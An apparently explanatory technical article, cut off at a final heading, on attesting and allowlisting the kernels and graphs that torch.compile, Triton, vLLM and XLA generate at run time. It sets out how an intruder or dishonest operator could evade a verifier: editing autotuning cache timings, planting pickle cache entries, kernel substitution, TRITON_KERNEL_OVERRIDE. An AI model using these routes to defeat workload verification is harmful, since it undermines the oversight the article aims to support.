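# Allowlisting the graphs and kernels that machine-learning compilers generate

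## What attestation measures, and what a compiler produces afterwards

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outside party, called the verifier, which software it started with. Security hardware in the machine hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier compares the hash with a known-good one and decides whether to trust the machine. Cloud customers use attestation to make sure their data reaches only software they have approved. Some proposals for AI governance call for similar assurance about what the owner of a data center is running.

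The method suits software completed before the machine starts, but much machine-learning software is not. A model does most of its arithmetic in kernels, which are compiled functions that run on a GPU or other accelerator. Compilers such as PyTorch's torch.compile, Google's XLA and NVIDIA's TensorRT generate many of these kernels, often after boot and on the machine that will run them. To check what the accelerator executes, a verifier could try to keep a list of approved compiled artifacts, meaning the kernel binaries, cache entries and other files or memory images that a compiler produces. Alternatively, it could check the model's operator graph (its tensor operations and the data flowing between them) against an expected architecture. Searches of papers and vendor documentation have found parts of both schemes, but no deployed verifier that keeps such a list for the run-time output of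 these three compilers.

### What the CPU signs

Attestation of AI workloads usually starts with a confidential virtual machine, a guest whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's own software cannot read it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version produces its measurement, the cryptographic hash that a verifier will later check. Before the guest runs, a small security processor on the CPU die takes in the guest's initial memory page by page. For each page it builds a record and hashes it:

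Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Each digest feeds into the next, so changing one byte, one address or the loading order changes the final value. When the guest asks for a report, the security processor puts that value in the report, adds 64 bytes that the guest supplies, and signs the report. The guest can put a random number from the verifier in those 64 bytes, which stops anyone from replaying an old report. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the digest with a known-good hash, called a reference value. The set of reference values that a verifier accepts is its allowlist. A match establishes "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. A backdoored image also produces a genuine measurement, so the verifier needs another way to determine which hashes belong to good software.

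In a typical boot, the digest covers the guest's firmware, the Linux kernel (the operating-system kernel, not a GPU kernel), the initial ramdisk, the kernel command line and the CPU's starting state. The digest leaves out file systems that the guest mounts later, code that it downloads, and everything that changes in memory while it runs.

System designers can extend that boundary. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has four run-time registers besides its build-time one, and a guest can use them to record software loaded after boot, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). *C8s* (2026) describes a digest that also covers user space and the deployed workload. This works well for files that already existed when someone built the image, but less well for run-time events. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation* describes an AI inference product whose measured boot extends to a read-only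 root file system. Those measurements are reproducible from the bootloader onward, except for a few platform values. Linux then records the user-space programs it runs, but the register for these records has no constant value to compare with, so a policy engine has to check the event log instead. Kernels that a compiler generates at run time are even harder to check, because the files themselves are new.

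### What the GPU signs

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have produced their own attestation reports since the Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces the process on an H100. The GPU returns a signed set of 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The signature chains to a key in the chip's fuses. The verifier reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's boot firmware) from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, compares them with the records, and fails the GPU if it finds any mismatch.

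The customer sees the outcome as a list of claims, all documented in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The current version lists 31 per GPU, covering certificate chains, the signatures and format of the reference files, driver and VBIOS versions, the match between measurements and reference values, freshness, hardware identity, secure boot and debug state. None of the three published versions includes a claim about an application kernel or a compiled model. Combining the GPU's evidence with the CPU's does not add one. Intel (2026) offers a service that combines them, checking the CPU evidence itself and by default forwarding the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Its sample token for Blackwell GPUs carries the same kinds of GPU claims.

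In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's driver module. The reply said that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver module directly. The developer concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver. The compiler is also a file in the guest, so the verifier can identify it only if the CPU-side measurement covers that file. A kernel that the compiler generates an hour after boot appears in neither the CPU's nor the GPU's attestation report.

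### One layer, from source to machine code

For example, the layer relu(xW + b) multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b and replaces negative results with zero. Under just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which generates machine code while the program runs, this layer passes through five forms.

| Stage | The layer at this stage | Before or after the machine's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Source program | A line or two of Python | Before, as a file in the image |
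| Operator graph | Matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, joined by the tensors that flow between them | After |
| Lowered and fused graph | One loop over tiles of the output, with the addition and ReLU folded into the multiplication | After |
| Kernel source | A function in a GPU language such as Triton, with tile sizes filled in | After |
| GPU machine code | Instructions for one GPU architecture | After |

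Lowering rewrites the graph in simpler operations that are closer to the hardware. Fusion merges operations so that intermediate results need not pass through the GPU's main memory. torch.compile works this way, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) lists graph capture, operator fusion and code generation among its steps. On NVIDIA hardware, the last row has two parts, an intermediate form called PTX and the native instructions, called SASS. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) notes that PTX can be translated to SASS ahead of time or only when the program launches the kernel. If a developer compiles everything in advance, all five rows move to "before", and the ordinary boot measurement can cover them.

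Real servers mix the two approaches. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, sends simpler layers such as normalization through torch.compile and leaves attention to specialized code. Depending on the configuration, this code is a ready-made library or a Triton kernel that also goes through a JIT compiler. One process can therefore run both kernels that came with the image and kernels generated after the process started.

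### Why the hash changes

Compiling the same source twice with the same compiler can produce different bytes. Autotuning, GPU-specific code generation, and caching all contribute.

Autotuning means timing several candidate kernels on the actual hardware and keeping the fastest. When a program first calls a tunable Triton kernel for a given kind of input, Triton compiles every candidate configuration and times each one on the GPU, according to *tritonBLAS* (2025). The candidates differ in tile size, number of thread groups and depth of pipelining, and these differences change the binary. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) analyzed the assembly code for 450 configurations of one attention kernel. Neither the code's length nor its mix of instructions explained why the tuner had picked configuration 67, so a verifier could hardly have predicted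 the winner from the code. Where two candidates run almost equally fast, timing noise can also change which one the tuner picks at the next start.

Confidential computing may make this worse. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that GPU event timers can return negative durations in confidential mode, because NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers to prevent leaks. They conclude that an autotuner's selections cannot be trusted in that mode. Triton's autotuner relies on event-based timing. They offer their conclusion as advice for people running benchmarks and did not count how often the autotuner's choice changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

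Code generation for a particular GPU is easier for a verifier to handle. Native instructions differ between architectures, and so do the best configurations. When Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica swapped the best settings between an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI250, performance dropped by at least 20%, in the worst case to 7% of the tuned speed, and some settings did not work at all on the other chip. The verifier can keep a separate set of reference values for each GPU model, since the attestation claims already include the model.

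A compiler can skip compilation when it finds a cached result. Tuning that attention kernel took about 24 hours per platform, most of it compilation, so operators have a strong reason to store the results. The compiler typically finds a stored result by its cache key, which is a hash of the compiler's inputs, not of the result itself. If the lookup succeeds, the GPU runs whatever bytes are in the cache. If it fails, the compiler generates new ones, and tuning may produce a different result.

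### What autotuning is worth

The obvious remedy is to switch autotuning off, which would slow many kernels only slightly. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned kernels with hand-picked defaults for 45 operators on an NVIDIA B200. The geometric mean gain was 1.18× in Triton and 1.22× in cuTile, a similar NVIDIA language, but the medians were only 1.07× and 1.06× because a minority of operators accounted for most of the benefit.

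Unfortunately, that minority includes kernels that language models depend on heavily. *WaveTune* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how far the best configuration could beat the default rule: 1.07× for ordinary dense matrix multiplication, 1.46× for the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, and 2.00× for FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel. Few operators would give up a factor of two on attention to make verification easier.

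Kernel tuning need not happen on the attested machine. Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues tuned an attention kernel for vLLM beforehand and reduced the results to two short rules that set tile sizes based on the sequence lengths and the GPU vendor. Those rules cut the kernel's latency by up to 9.8× for short prompts on an H100. Fixed rules like these lead to only a handful of binaries per GPU, few enough for a verifier to list.

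### Counting the hashes

When tuning stays on the machine, the size of the allowlist depends on what each hash covers. Suppose a model compiles to n kernels, and each has k candidates so close in speed that the tuner might pick any of them. Such near-ties seem common. PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* compares two search methods for its kernel language Helion. One tries about a tenth as many configurations as the other, but the resulting kernels differ in speed by about 1% on average.

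Suppose a model has n kernels and the compiler chooses among k candidates for each. If the verifier hashes the whole bundle of compiled kernels at once, every combination of choices gives a different hash, so the allowlist may need up to kⁿ entries. If the verifier hashes each kernel separately, n × k entries suffice. A hypothetical model with 40 kernels and two candidates each would need 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, bundle hashes, but only 80 kernel hashes. The per-kernel list stays manageable even with many more candidates. The matrix-multiplication kernel that Zhang and colleagues studied has about 3,000 configurations, and listing that many for each of the 40 kernels would take 120,000 hashes, less than four megabytes at 32 bytes each.

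The shorter list approves each kernel individually and leaves out where in the model it belongs. An attacker could therefore replace one approved kernel with another, which Lindenmeier and colleagues call kernel substitution, and every hash would still match.

### Why two correct kernels can disagree

Rounding makes it hard for a verifier to compare outputs instead of bytes. A computer rounds after each floating-point addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258. Most kernels keep their running sums in 32 bits, where the gaps are far smaller, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*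 (2025) gives examples of the same effect in that format.

Each element of a matrix product is a long sum, and the kernel's configuration sets the order of the additions. Tile size determines which products the kernel adds first. Split-K cuts the sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines them at the end. Two valid candidates from the same autotuning run can therefore give slightly different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units, also round differently internally from one generation to the next.

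These differences are mostly not random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly with the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs held fixed. The outputs were identical to the bit, except with certain kernels for integer-quantized models, in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%. A verifier can therefore compare outputs exactly only if it can reproduce the order of additions, which again requires knowing a good deal about the kernels that ran. A verifier without that knowledge has to allow a tolerance, and a dishonest operator can hide deviations within it.

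### Two adversaries

The value of a check depends on whom it has to stop. One adversary is an intruder who tampers with compiled code on somebody else's machine. Lindenmeier and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a kernel on disk or in memory before it reaches the GPU, and they point out that NVIDIA's runtime does not verify that a kernel is the intended one. A cache of compiled kernels is an attractive target because the program loads and runs what it finds there. In this case, the machine's owner wants to help the verifier and can sign the cache and keep the signing key elsewhere. A check that runs on the machine also has some value as long as the intruder cannot disable it.

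The other adversary is the machine's operator, who wants to deceive the verifier. Cankaya considers an operator who is party to an AI agreement and complies only while the chance of getting caught is high. Such an operator chooses the guest image, the model and the compiler settings, so they don't need to tamper with a cache. They can give an approved compiler an unapproved program and get a genuine kernel for the wrong computation. A check on the machine helps only if the verifier has approved the image containing the check and the attestation covers that image.

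The operator also has physical access to the hardware. SEV-SNP relies on the assumption that whoever hosts the machine will not carry out invasive physical attacks on it, and Asad and colleagues cite several practical demonstrations of physical attacks on current designs. The assumption is reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but much weaker for a government hiding a training run. If such an operator can forge the launch measurement, no list of kernel hashes that depends on that measurement will help.

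## PyTorch's torch.compile and its caches

A developer uses torch.compile by adding one line above a Python function, and PyTorch compiles the function when the program first calls it. Execution waits until compilation finishes, as the PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) explains, but local and remote caches let later runs avoid most of that wait. The compiler changes quickly. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on October 28, eight weeks and 3,117 commits after version 2.14.

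Four components do the work in turn: TorchDynamo, AOTAutograd, Inductor and Triton. Each produces something that a verifier could hash.

### From a Python function to a GPU binary

TorchDynamo intercepts the function when Python is about to run it, follows the calls inside it, and records the tensor operations as a graph in PyTorch's FX format. This step is called graph capture. Dynamo also sets guards, which are conditions that must hold for the graph to stay valid, such as an input having a particular shape and number format. If a later call fails a guard, Dynamo captures the function again. The graph and guards normally exist only in memory, but newer PyTorch code can save and reload the guards. It also records the text of the source code that went into the graph, along with a checksum.

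For training, AOTAutograd extends the graph with the operations that compute gradients, then splits it into a forward graph and a backward graph. Inference needs only the forward graph.

Inductor fuses operations and writes source code for kernels, mostly in Triton, and for a wrapper program that allocates memory and launches the kernels in order. For the layer relu(xW + b), Inductor might call a library for the multiplication and generate one kernel for the addition and ReLU, or generate a single kernel for everything. Since version 2.14, according to PyTorch (2026), Inductor can also generate matrix multiplication kernels with NVIDIA's CUTLASS toolkit. Its autotuner compares the CUTLASS kernels with Triton kernels and with the precompiled kernels in PyTorch's own library, ATen.

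Triton translates each kernel into GPU machine code through several intermediate forms. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists the files Triton caches: two Triton representations, an LLVM representation, PTX, the final binary (a cubin file on NVIDIA hardware) and metadata. Operators can reduce the cache's size by up to 77% by storing only the binary and metadata, but reviewers then have no readable version of the kernel.

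| Component | What it produces | What a matching hash would establish |
|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo | Operator graph and guards | The program asked for the approved operations |
| AOTAutograd | Forward and backward graphs | The same, including the gradient computation |
| Inductor | Kernel source and wrapper program | The compiler wrote the approved source, though tile sizes may still vary |
| Triton | GPU binary and metadata | The file contains the approved instructions, provided the GPU loads that file |

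For inference, developers can use AOTInductor to run the whole pipeline before deployment and ship the result as an ordinary file. The caches are for programs that compile at run time.

### What the caches contain

Ulgen, in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, describes several caches, which PyTorch keeps by default in a temporary directory on the local disk:

- The FX graph cache stores Inductor's results. An entry is a serialized object with the generated source, any conditions on input sizes and, by default, the Triton binaries.
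- The AOTAutograd cache works one stage earlier, so a hit also saves deriving the backward graph.
- The Triton cache stores the binary of each kernel and the intermediate forms.
- The autotuning cache stores the results of timing kernels.
- The PGO cache (for profile-guided optimization) stores decisions about which tensor dimensions vary from call to call.

The autotuning and PGO caches affect which kernels run, although they contain no kernels themselves. In PyTorch 2.6, one autotuning cache is a JSON file that lists a measured time for each candidate. If the file has times for all of them, Inductor picks the fastest without measuring again. An intruder could therefore change Inductor's choice by editing one number. The compiler would have generated the chosen kernel legitimately, so an allowlist that includes every candidate would accept it.

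A program can pack its cache entries into one portable bundle with `save_cache_artifacts`, and another machine can unpack it with `load_cache_artifacts`. Each entry has a type, a key and some content, and the loader writes the content into the cache for that type, under that key, without checking a signature or digest. PyTorch refuses to use entries from a different code version, which protects against stale entries but not forged ones.

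The bundle is an ordinary file, so a developer can make it at build time and either sign it or put it in the guest image, where the launch measurement covers it. Confirming its hash by rebuilding it would be harder. The object that PyTorch serializes for the FX graph cache has a field for the compilation time in nanoseconds, so two builds would probably differ even if every kernel were identical. A verifier could avoid this problem by approving one particular bundle, or by extracting the binaries and hashing them separately.

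Machines can also share results through a database. *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, by Ulgen and Larsen, describes remote versions of the FX graph, AOTAutograd and autotuning caches, which all use Redis and are off by default. When Inductor finds a compiled graph in the remote cache, it saves a local copy for later runs, so a file in the local cache does not show that the local machine compiled it. Replicate's *Torch compile caching* (2025) reports that the hosting company's models have started two to three times faster since it began reusing compiled artifacts across instances.

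### What goes into the keys

The FX graph cache and the Triton cache both use SHA-256 hashes of the compiler's inputs as keys. The FX graph key inputs listed below are from PyTorch 2.6. Newer code for the AOTAutograd cache still imports the same key class, but some of its fields may have changed by version 2.15. Red Hat documented Triton's key in May 2025. The last column comes from AWS Neuron's *Compilation Cache*, which covers the compiler for Amazon's Trainium chips.

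| Kind of input | FX graph key | Triton key | AWS Neuron key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Graph, constants, source of user-written Triton kernels | Kernel source, name, constants and attributes | Graph structure |
| Data | Metadata such as number format, shape and strides | Argument types | Number format, shape and strides |
| Compiler | Hash of PyTorch's source files, Triton's version hash, CUDA version | Triton version and hash of its core files | Versions of the framework, compiler and kernel library |
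| Hardware | GPU name | GPU platform and architecture | Chip generation |
| Settings | Inductor configuration, matrix-multiplication precision, determinism settings, IDs of custom passes | Options such as the number of warps, certain environment variables | Compiler flags, grouping of processes |

When a model's weights enter the graph as inputs, the key includes their shapes but not their values. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can therefore share a key, which is correct because the same kernels work for both. A verifier that also needs to check the weights has to measure them separately.

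The keys change more often than the kernels because they depend on a hash of PyTorch's source files. Editing a comment anywhere in PyTorch's Python code gives every graph a new key, even if the compiler generates the same binaries. At the current pace of PyTorch releases, a verifier with an allowlist of keys would have to replace the whole list about every two months.

The key can also stay the same when the compiler's inputs change. Developers can add their own graph-rewriting passes to Inductor. For these passes, PyTorch includes a developer-supplied ID in the key, not a hash of the pass's code, so a dishonest operator could rewrite a pass and keep its ID.

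### Why a matching key does not identify the kernel

To look up a compiled graph in PyTorch 2.6, Inductor computes the key, opens the directory with that name, and loads the files there one by one. It uses the first entry whose stored conditions on variable input sizes hold for the current call, or that has no such conditions. It does not check the stored kernel itself at any point.

PyTorch hashes the content when it saves a cache entry and uses the hash as the file's name. However, the lookup code doesn't recompute that hash, and it goes through every file in the directory regardless of name.

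If an intruder replaces the cached binary for relu(xW + b) with one that leaves out the bias, Inductor still computes the same key, because the graph, the input shapes and the settings have not changed. It then finds the altered entry and runs it. Even without an intruder, two machines with the same GPU model can store different binaries under the same key because of timing noise.

The cache entries use Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. For an intruder with write access, planting a malicious entry is easier than altering kernels. That entry could take over the whole process, including any check that runs inside it. A program outside the process would therefore have to hash the files before PyTorch opens them.

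Triton also has a documented setting that bypasses its cache. With `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1`, Triton first looks for a replacement kernel in a separate directory and uses it if there is one. Developers use this to test hand-edited kernels. A verifier would need to know that the setting was off, or what the directory contained.

### A cold start and a warm start

Suppose a server with empty caches runs relu(xW + b). Dynamo captures the graph, then AOTAutograd and Inductor compute their cache keys and find no matching entries. Inductor writes the source, Triton compiles it, and the GPU runs the result after any autotuning. PyTorch then saves the artifacts. If the launch measurement covers the compiler, the verifier knows which program generated the kernel, but not what the kernel contains.

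The next day the server restarts from the same image, with the cache still on its disk. Dynamo captures the graph again, but this time the lookup succeeds. PyTorch loads the stored entry, unpacks the Triton binaries and runs them without invoking the code generator or Triton's compiler. Those binaries may come from the previous day's run, a colleague's bundle or a shared database. If the launch measurement doesn't cover the cache disk, the measurement is the same on both days, even though the GPU code came from the measured compiler on the first day and from an unmeasured file on the second.

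A verifier could forbid warm starts, but startup would then take longer. PyTorch's *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero* (2024) estimated that in most training benchmarks Dynamo takes 5–10% of compilation time, AOTAutograd 40–45%, and Inductor, including Triton, about half. Caching the results of the later stages could therefore cut compilation time by 90% or more.

Dynamo runs on both days, so the verifier's software could compare the captured graph with an expected one even when the kernels come from a cache. It would have less information about the later stages. Torch-Spyre's *Inductor Debug Artifacts* notes that Inductor writes no new debugging files when it reuses cached results, so a developer who wants to inspect the intermediate forms has to disable the caches and recompile.

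### How the set of artifacts changes during a run

A program can produce new kernels long after its first request. By default, torch.compile compiles a function for the exact input sizes it first receives. If a later call has a different size, a guard fails and PyTorch compiles another version, in which that dimension is a variable. The PGO cache records that the size changed, so the next run can start with the variable-size version and never generate the fixed-size kernels. An allowlist recorded on a machine with a full PGO cache could therefore lack kernels that a new machine, whose cache is empty, will legitimately generate.

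The two versions may also give slightly different results. drisspg (2025), who develops attention code for PyTorch, explains that the compiler chooses block sizes differently when it knows the sequence length in advance, and that block sizes affect rounding.

Graph breaks split a model into several graphs, each with its own key and kernels. A break occurs where Dynamo cannot trace the Python code, for example at certain branches that depend on a tensor's value. Dynamo ends the graph there, lets Python run that code, and starts a new graph afterwards. Operations between graphs run on PyTorch's precompiled kernels and leave nothing in the compiler's caches. A verifier that collects the graphs therefore gets only fragments of the model, and unhashed Python code determines how often and in what order they run. PyTorch has a tool that lists each break and its reason, and since version 2.9 developers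 can switch between resuming after a break and raising an error. A verifier could require the error, but that would rule out models that need graph breaks.

The max-autotune mode makes the choice of kernel depend more heavily on timing. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* shows a log for multiplying an 8 × 2048 matrix by a 2048 × 3072 one. The fastest Triton kernel took 0.0130 milliseconds, the next 0.0134, and the ready-made library kernel 0.0160. The two Triton kernels are different binaries, and their times differ by only 3%, so timing noise could reverse their order. When the library kernel is fastest, the machine code comes from a file in the image, and the verifier needs no new entry.

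Tuning normally finishes before a kernel goes into regular use. An optional setting in newer PyTorch code instead spreads tuning over real calls. Each call runs and times one candidate, and the slow candidates gradually drop out. Meanwhile, several binaries for the same operation process real data. The setting is off by default, and a verifier would probably want it to stay off.

### What the deterministic setting fixes

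Inductor has a deterministic setting that removes some of this variation. According to a comment in PyTorch's source, the setting skips on-device benchmarking where it is known to affect numerical results, and programs will run more slowly. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the changes. For matrix multiplication, convolution and attention templates, Inductor uses the kernel that PyTorch would run without compilation. For reductions, which combine many numbers into one, it picks a configuration by rule instead of by timing. It also stops using benchmarks to order computation and communication, and no longer shrinks reduction tiles to keep the GPU busier.

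Experiments by drisspg with FlexAttention, a PyTorch function for programming custom variants of attention, show why reductions matter. drisspg used a test option that makes the autotuner choose at random, as if its measurements were pure noise. The gradients for attention's query and key inputs then differed between runs, while the gradient for its value input stayed the same.

The cause was hard to find because the main backward kernel had the same configuration every time and Inductor's generated source was identical between runs. The difference came from a small preparatory kernel that multiplies two tensors and sums the products. The autotuner had chosen different configurations for this kernel, which changed the order of the additions. The sum affects the query and key gradients but not the value gradient. When drisspg forced a single configuration and applied a related bug fix, the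 difference disappeared. All three gradients also matched bit for bit with the deterministic setting on.

A verifier that hashed only the source Inductor generated would have found matching hashes even though the GPU ran differently configured kernels and produced different gradients. To catch the difference, a verifier needs to hash the binary, or the source together with the chosen configuration.

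A test on whole models gave similar results. PyTorch's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script* describes running each model twice and distorting the benchmark timings on the second run. The results of BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet changed in the default mode but not in the deterministic one. DistillGPT2's results did not change even in the default mode.

The setting removes benchmarking only where the developers know that the choice affects the numbers, so it does not guarantee identical choices or identical bytes. An element-wise operation such as ReLU gives the same answer with any tile size, so Inductor can still time several versions and keep the fastest. PyTorch's reproducibility advice applies only to a specific platform, device and PyTorch release, so outputs may also differ across these. The allowlist should still become shorter, because matrix multiplications go back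 to library kernels that a verifier can measure with the image. PyTorch has a stricter batch-invariant mode that also keeps the kernel for each sample stable when the batch size changes.

Developers who cannot accept the slowdown can set the choices by hand. drisspg recommends tuning FlexAttention during development, then writing the best settings into the program and turning off tuning in production. The launch measurement can then cover the settings as part of the source code.

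### How vLLM uses the cache

vLLM, the model server described earlier, uses torch.compile by default. As of version 0.10.2 it names its cache directory with a hash of vLLM's settings, PyTorch's settings and the source files that Dynamo traced. If someone edits one of those files, vLLM uses a new directory and compiles again. Operators can copy the directory to other servers so that they start faster.

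The documentation illustrates this process with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Dynamo saves the captured graph and the rewritten Python function as readable files. vLLM then cuts the graph at each attention operation, leaving 17 pieces besides the attention operations. The first and last pieces are unique, but the 15 in the middle are identical and share a key, so the cache holds only three compiled graphs. The next time vLLM starts, it loads these from disk and skips Inductor.

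vLLM finishes all compilation before it accepts requests, and no request can trigger more. This helps a verifier a great deal, because a measuring program in the image could hash the complete set of files just before the server opens. The set is also small by default: vLLM compiles each piece once for all batch sizes and leaves autotuning off. If the operator asks for special versions for batch sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, the three graphs can become as many as 15, and autotuning switches on for the special versions.

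The saved graph covers only part of the model. Attention appears as a single custom operation, so the graph doesn't show which attention kernel runs. The graph also leaves out the final layer that scores the possible next tokens, and the sampling step that picks one. A verifier could match the graph file exactly and still miss a change in any of these.

vLLM also records CUDA graphs, which are sequences of kernel launches that the GPU can replay as a unit. They add no new machine code, but they determine which kernels run and in what order. Since vLLM builds them in memory at startup, hashing the cache directory would not cover them.

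AWS Neuron's version of vLLM has an option that would suit a verifier. It treats a missing cache entry as a fatal error, so a server runs only graphs that another team has compiled and tested. PyTorch, by contrast, logs a warning when it cannot load a cached graph and then compiles a replacement. Neuron's option sets the list of graphs in advance but does not protect the contents of the files. Neuron finds each file by an MD5 hash of the inputs in the table above, and its documentation describes no check of the file itself, so someone who can write to the shared directory could replace a tested file under the same key.

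## XLA and stored autotuning decisions

XLA can also treat a missing cache entry as a fatal error, but the entry holds a tuning decision, such as a tile size, instead of a finished kernel. XLA then generates the kernel from that decision. A verifier could therefore approve everything that goes into a compilation, including the tuner's choices, and check the result by recompiling.

### The graph before and after optimization

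Frameworks such as JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, give XLA a program in StableHLO. StableHLO has about 100 operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, on tensors of fixed size. XLA optimizes the program in a closely related form called HLO (high-level operations). An HLO program is an operator graph written as text, with the shape and number format of every result.

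The *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* from OpenXLA, the open-source project that maintains XLA, follows the compilation of a JAX function that computes −((a × b) · 0.125) for two matrices. The unoptimized HLO converts a from 8-bit integers to BF16, multiplies the matrices, scales the product and negates it. A series of passes then rewrites the graph. One pass splits the work across devices and adds the communication between them. Another chooses each tensor's memory layout and inserts copies where two operations need different layouts.

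The most important pass is fusion. In OpenXLA's example, summing x + y · z takes three kernels without XLA and one with it. XLA compiles each fusion to exactly one GPU kernel, so a verifier with the optimized graph can tell which generated kernels to expect. For other operations, XLA may call ready-made kernels from NVIDIA's libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural-network operations.

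XLA combines the whole JAX example into one fusion. The optimized graph records that Triton will generate the kernel, with tiles of 64 in each dimension, two pipeline stages and four warps (groups of 32 threads). It also does the scaling and negation in 32-bit numbers instead of BF16, so the two graphs no longer match operation by operation.

A verifier could hash either the unoptimized graph or the optimized one. The unoptimized graph identifies the computation that the program specifies, and it changes less often. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) found that the same unoptimized program compiled into different optimized programs on two generations of Google's TPU accelerators. The optimized graph is closer to what the chip runs, but its hash changes whenever the tuner picks different tile sizes. Fusion decisions should be more stable, because XLA makes them with a cost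 model (thomasjoerg, *Cost Models in XLA GPU*).

StableHLO also has a versioned file format, the portable artifact. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility* promises that newer software will read these files for five years. Software up to two years older can also read them, unless the program uses newer features. In both cases the program keeps its meaning. A verifier could therefore approve one artifact and keep its hash through many XLA releases, whereas PyTorch's cache keys change with every release.

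OpenXLA's promise does not cover numerical accuracy or other forms of the program, such as its readable text. OpenXLA also does not promise that exporting a model twice gives the same bytes, although its tests suggest that it might. OpenXLA (2023) proposed writing a test program in an older version's format with the newest code and comparing the result with a stored file. A verifier would still do better to approve a saved file and have the server load it than to rely on a fresh export.

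### Different binaries and different runs

OpenXLA distinguishes two reasons why a GPU program can give different results, one of which arises at compile time. XLA's autotuner times candidate implementations from cuBLAS, cuDNN, Triton and XLA's own code generators. Which one runs fastest can change with the GPU's temperature, its clock speed or the operating system's scheduling.

Even the same binary can give different results from run to run, because operations such as scatter, like the integer-quantized kernels in Cankaya's tests, have no fixed order of additions. This affects a verifier that compares outputs but not one that hashes binaries.

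Pazienza tested how recompilation affects AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, which runs on JAX and XLA. For each prediction, the model generates five candidate structures and ranks them. Pazienza made 300 predictions on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, then repeated them in new processes that compiled the model from scratch. Only 35 of the 1,500 structures were identical, and the top-ranked one changed in 7.3% of predictions. When Pazienza reran a sample of predictions with the already compiled program, the output files were identical except for timestamps. With autotuning off, all 300 predictions were identical after recompilation. The differences therefore almost certainly came from the tuner's choices.

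### Controls and their costs

XLA has several settings that limit this variation. The table summarizes how OpenXLA and OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describe them.

| Setting | What XLA does | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xla_gpu_per_fusion_autotune_cache_dir` | Keeps one file of tuning results for each distinct fusion | The user has to manage the directory | XLA tunes any missing fusion live and adds the result |
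| `xla_gpu_dump_autotune_results_to` and `xla_gpu_load_autotune_results_from` | Saves all results for a program in one file, and reads them back | The user has to renew the file when the model, GPU type or compiler changes | XLA tunes any missing fusion live |
| `xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss` | Uses stored results only | Someone has to prepare a complete record | Compilation stops if an entry is missing |
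| `xla_gpu_autotune_level=0` | Takes the default or first valid configuration | Kernels may be slower | There is no error, so a slow kernel may go unnoticed |
| `xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` | Avoids operations whose results vary from run to run | Some operations, such as scatter, can become much slower, and XLA rules out some fast kernels | Compilation stops if an operation has no deterministic version |

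OpenXLA warns that the cache directory and the single file may not work well together, so a verifier should require one or the other.

In Pazienza's test, runs with autotuning turned off took only 1% longer. Each run included compilation, so the time saved on tuning may have offset the extra time from slower kernels, and a server that compiles once and runs for weeks could slow down more. Pazienza also tried `xla_gpu_deterministic_ops`, an older and broader setting than the last one in the table. It made recompiled runs identical on three GPU models, but the runs took 3–27% longer. On the L4, it changed the top-ranked structure in 11.3% of predictions compared with the default, so an operator who turns it on midway through a project will get some different answers.

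It is unclear whether the newer setting disables live autotuning. Sergachev, in *[GPU] Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops*, introduced it so that developers could exclude nondeterministic operations and still autotune. But OpenXLA's current page on determinism lists disabling live autotuning among the setting's effects. A verifier that wants no live autotuning should therefore also require autotune level 0 or forbid cache misses.

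### What an autotune record contains

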